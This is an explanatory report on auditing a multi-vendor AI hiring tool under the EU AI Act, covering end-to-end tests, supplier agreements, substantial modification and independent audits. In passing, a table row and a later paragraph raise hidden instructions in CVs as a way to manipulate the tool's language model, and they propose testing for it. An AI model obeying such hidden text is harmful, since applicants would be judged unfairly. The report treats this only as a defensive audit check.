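To locate the cause, the auditor replaces the parser's output with fields that staff typed by hand, then runs the rest of the tool again. The tool now rejects 20 from each group. The other 40 rejections therefore depended on the parser's output, although the ranking model might also be too sensitive to the parser's small mistakes. The company's original model test used hand-typed fields throughout, so it could not have found this fault.

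A recruiter and a data scientist should then review the remaining rejections together. The recruiter can judge whether each rejection was reasonable, and the data scientist can work out why it happened. Davis and colleagues describe a similar recommendation by Mahajan and colleagues for AI in radiology, where a radiologist and a data scientist read every case in which the AI failed. The result depends on how well the recruiters judged who was qualified, so the auditor should also record where they disagreed.

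The auditor also has to watch recruiters use the tool, preferably with past or invented applicants so that nobody loses a real job. The auditor can plant some wrong scores and can also use the reordering experiment from Benbouzid and colleagues. Half of the recruiters see the applicants in the tool's order, and half see the same applicants shuffled. If applicants near the top get most of the invitations in both groups, position on the screen matters more than it should.

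The auditor should also record how often recruiters open the full CV. If they rarely do, the company may need to change the screen, even if the ranking model is excellent.

These results apply only to the combination the auditor tested. The audit file therefore has to record the versions of the parser and both models, the language model's instructions and settings, the screen design, and the cut-off each employer uses. Two employers could run the same ranking model with cut-offs of 60 and 75 and reject very different numbers of people. If someone complains in October about a rejection in March, the auditor will need to reconstruct the system as it was in March.

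Finally, the auditor sets triggers for repeating the work. Paul and Nandy match the response to the change, with automatic tests within four hours for some changes, an additional manual review within 48 hours for others, and a full reassessment if the system gains a new capability. The hiring tool could follow a similar scheme:

- After a change to the language model's instructions, the company reruns the automatic tests and checks a sample of summaries.
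- After a change to the parser, the ranking model or the cut-off, it repeats the interface and end-to-end tests.
- After a redesign of the screen, it observes recruiters again.
- If an employer starts hiring in another country, or complaints build up, the auditor goes back to the boundary and the map.

The company should also repeat the end-to-end test on a fixed date, because the applicants can change even if the software doesn't. Most of these triggers don't involve a change to the ranking model, so a company that repeated its audit only after retraining that model would miss them. The triggers are separate from the legal test for a new conformity assessment, although the audit results may help the company apply it.

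## Auditing a system built from several companies' components

An auditor who works through those steps soon reaches the language model, which belongs to another firm. That firm can change or withdraw the model while the rest of the hiring tool stays the same. The software company is still responsible for the whole tool, because buying a component doesn't transfer a provider's duties to the seller. The software company therefore needs evidence about a model it doesn't control.

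### How a customer can become the provider

Responsibility can also move to a customer. Under the current law, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- **Puts its own name on a high-risk system.** A recruitment agency might sell the hiring tool under its own brand. The two companies can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
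- **Substantially modifies a high-risk system** that remains high-risk afterwards.
- **Changes the intended purpose** of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The employer who connected two office agents and told them to pick ten applicants may have done this.

The original provider then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", though the software company would presumably remain responsible for every copy the customer hadn't altered. It also has to help the new provider. The July amendment specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing.

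That list would give an auditor most of what they need. But the original provider is freed from the duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general office assistant has good reason to say so in its terms. An employer that used the assistant for hiring anyway would then have a provider's duties without a right to this help.

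Some employers may not notice that they have changed a system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. HR staff start using it to summarise CVs, and some later use it to compare candidates, although nobody decided to deploy it for hiring. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The paper is part of a series by the think tank CERRE that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which could benefit from lighter duties.

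### When a modification is substantial

To be substantial, a modification must be unplanned and must affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. Schnurr applies this test to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Those changes are probably substantial, but smaller ones are harder to judge:

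- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises.
- It regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly.

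Whether a change makes a customer a provider depends largely on what the original assessment covered, so the original provider can partly decide this in advance. If the software company assesses its hiring tool with cut-offs from 50 to 80, an employer that moves from 70 to 60 is making a planned change. The same adjustment might make the employer a provider if the company assessed only a cut-off of 70. A broad assessment costs more before the sale but leaves customers with less legal risk.

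According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide (the EU's general guide to product rules) doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification didn't affect. In a pipeline, though, it may be hard to show that a component is unaffected. For example, a new parser changes the ranking model's input, even if nobody has changed the model itself.

The definition also fits badly when a supplier makes the change. Suppose the language-model firm updates its model, and the summaries begin to leave out foreign qualifications. The hiring tool has changed, perhaps substantially, even though the software company did nothing. Article 25 applies to any third party that makes a substantial modification, so a literal reading could make the language-model firm the provider of the hiring tool. That would be strange, since the firm may not know the tool exists.

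A combination can become riskier without any substantial modification. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects AI systems from four vendors. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and a ward monitor uses that score to set its alarm thresholds. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its original assessment allowed, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward monitor's makers validated it on the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though each vendor could correctly report that it had made no substantial modification.

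Many small updates can also add up to a substantial change. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically, though doing so would add to the compliance burden. The law is unclear even for a single change. Ebers and Penagos (2026), whom Davis and colleagues cite, find it ambiguous when a system integrator's modifications become significant enough to trigger legal obligations.

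The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* requires the Commission to clarify this in guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. The Commission's list of planned guidance, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes both. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) promised guidance during 2026. The AI Office was still developing these guidelines in June, according to Schnurr, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published either set by early December.

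### The written agreement with suppliers

A provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. Under Article 25(4), the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendment added AI models to the list by name, so the requirement clearly covers the hiring tool's language model.

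Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the hiring tool's parser were open-source, its developers would have no obligations to the software company under this paragraph, and the company would have to produce its own evidence about the parser.

The article doesn't list what the agreement should contain. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) proposes what it could include for several of the provider's duties. For accuracy and robustness, a supplier might disclose the component's average performance, how much it varies between settings, what could make it worse, and how the supplier measured it. For incidents, the supplier might report serious problems other customers have had with the same component. Schnurr also distinguishes information that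 a supplier should send unprompted, such as notice of an update, from answers to a customer's questions. An auditor needs both, because nobody at the software company can ask about a change they haven't heard of.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. If the software company rents the language model through a cloud service, its agreement would be with the cloud service, which would have to obtain the information from the model's maker. This is more practical than asking a small company to find and negotiate with every firm further up the chain. Some of those firms, such as the operator of a search engine that an AI agent consults while running, may not know that they are supplying a high-risk system.

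The disadvantage is that information can stop at an intermediate supplier. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) doesn't mention agreements between suppliers. The cloud service can therefore pass on only what its own contract with the model's maker entitles it to. Article 25(4) also doesn't clearly support the proposed limit, since it refers to any third party that supplies a component used in the system.

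Bargaining power may matter more than the wording, because a small software company that buys access to a large firm's model will often have to accept standard terms. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but they would be voluntary.

### What the language model's maker must disclose

The maker of a general-purpose AI model also has a duty that doesn't depend on a contract. Article 53(1)(b), as adopted in 2024, requires it to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. For an auditor of the hiring tool, they compare as follows:

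| What the auditor needs to know | What Annex XII lists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the maker allows use in hiring | Intended tasks, suitable types of system, acceptable use policy | Little |
| Whether a long CV fits | Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Little |
| Which version wrote a given summary | Release date and relevant software versions | Notice of changes, and a right to keep the old version |
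| What the model learned from | Type and origin of the data, and how the maker curated it | Results of bias tests |
| How often summaries omit qualifications | Nothing specific | Error rates, including for CVs in other languages |
| Whether hidden text in a CV can manipulate it | Nothing specific | Known weaknesses and safeguards |
| What happened to one applicant's CV | Nothing | The maker's own logs, such as a record of filtered text |
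| Whether other customers had similar problems | Nothing | Incident reports |
| Whether the model will remain available | Nothing | Notice before withdrawal |

Annex XII sets only a minimum. The software company could argue that it can't comply with the Act without knowing the model's main weaknesses, so the maker must disclose them. But the maker could reply that a general description of limitations is enough. It also has no particular reason to have measured how well its model summarises nurses' CVs.

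The auditor can fill some of these gaps by running several hundred CVs through the model, counting the missing qualifications and trying hidden instructions. The software company can keep its own record of what it sent and received. Testing can't reveal other customers' incidents or next month's update, so the company has to get that information through the agreement under Article 25(4).

Article 53(2) exempts makers of open-source models from the Annex XII documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. But Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement, makes no exception for open-source general-purpose models, so a company that downloads a free language model may need an agreement with a maker it has never contacted. Under Schnurr's reading, the requirement would probably not apply, because the two have no contract about the hiring tool. The company would at least have its own copy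 of the model, which it could keep unchanged and test for as long as it liked.

### How often suppliers take part in audits

Published work on whole-system audits seldom discusses suppliers. Of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed, 25.9% discuss direct involvement by outside vendors, who help with the audit trail but don't lead the audit. One of the reviewed documents, by Mökander and Floridi, covers an ethics audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca. Outside partners had supplied some of the training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

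A supplier can also cut off access altogether. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. If this happened to the hiring tool's provider, the provider could switch to another language model within days, but its evidence about the summaries would apply only to the old model. An auditor should therefore ask whether the provider has already tested a replacement.

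Articles 25(4) and 53(1)(b) address how responsibilities and information should pass down the supply chain, although both leave a lot unspecified. Davis and colleagues overlook them when they say that no such rules exist. Their concern about the spread of responsibility is better founded. As it becomes cheaper to build on other companies' models, more companies face liability and evaluation becomes more fragmented. They cite Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), who discuss regulating these downstream developers. Regulating only the model's maker would miss faults that arise in the hiring tool, but regulating the software company helps only if it can get the evidence it needs.

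### Compliance Cards

Standard records could make this evidence easier to collect. Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance Cards*, proposed a system that works in three steps:

1. The supplier of each dataset or model fills in a card about it, and the provider fills in a card about the whole project.
2. Each card lists characteristics relevant to the Act, with answers in a fixed format such as yes, no or a number.
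3. A program applies a series of if-then rules to all the cards and predicts whether the whole project complies.

Suppliers can fill in their cards at any time, without knowing who will use them. A developer choosing between two language models could combine each model's card with the rest and compare the predictions immediately. This could also save money. Marino and colleagues cite the Commission's estimate that reviewing the documentation of an AI safety component would take 1 to 2.5 days and cost €3,000 to €7,500.

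If the rules represent the Act correctly, a negative prediction can reveal a real gap, as when a supplier admits that it never checked its training data for bias. A positive prediction is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the declared answers satisfy the rules. The parser and ranking model could both have perfect cards even if the assembled tool rejected many qualified people with two-column CVs. Components such as the cut-off and the recruiter's screen also have no separate card, so the provider would have to describe them on the project card.

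The prediction is also only as reliable as the suppliers' answers. Marino and colleagues left checking the cards to future work. They mention cryptographic proofs, which could confirm a model's accuracy without revealing the model, and tests on a platform's own servers with digitally signed results. They hadn't yet measured the predictions' accuracy against a manual analysis. Their rules predate the first harmonised standard and the July 2026 amendment, so a company would need to update them before use.

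### The dispute over independent auditors

Someone outside the companies involved could check suppliers' claims. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes first-party audits by the developer, second-party audits by contractors it pays, and third-party audits by organisations with no contractual tie to it. Under internal control, the software company's assessment of its hiring tool is a first-party audit. Hiring a consultancy would make it a second-party audit, and the consultancy might be lenient with its client.

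Hartmann and colleagues want researchers, journalists and civil society groups to have access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They contrast the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and gives approved researchers access to data. They also argue that sending inputs to a system and observing its outputs is not enough to audit it. Such a test of the hiring tool could show that its summaries omit foreign qualifications but might not show why.

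Suppliers have reasons to resist sharing information. Schnurr lists source code and model weights among the assets that may need protection, and notes that attackers could exploit information about security weaknesses. A supplier with thousands of customers could also face many broad requests, and might stop selling to makers of high-risk systems. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets when an original provider helps a new one. It doesn't mention the written agreements in Article 25(4), but recital 88 extends similar protection to them.

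Davis and colleagues reply that other industries also have trade secrets and still allow audits. For example, IT auditors have full access to reports on a company's operations, and regulators have full access to the systems examined under an international audit programme for medical devices. These examples support access for professional auditors and regulators, who usually work under confidentiality rules, more strongly than they support the same access for journalists or campaign groups, who often aim to publish what they find.

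Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. The hiring tool's provider would have to pay for an outside auditor, and every other customer of the language-model firm might pay someone to ask the same questions. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check a supplier's confidential information and report the result to its customers. If one such audit cost €200,000 and 1,000 customers split the bill, each would pay €200. Article 25(4) doesn't itself provide for this arrangement, but companies could set it up in their contracts.

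A shared audit would still test only a component, so the software company would also need someone to examine the summaries inside its own tool. That person could do most of the work without seeing the language model's weights, because the parser, the ranking model, the cut-off and the screen all belong to the software company. They would mainly need the language-model firm to keep the model's version fixed during the tests, give notice before changing it, and name an engineer to contact if a fault seems to come from the model. The firm could do all of this without revealing a trade secret.
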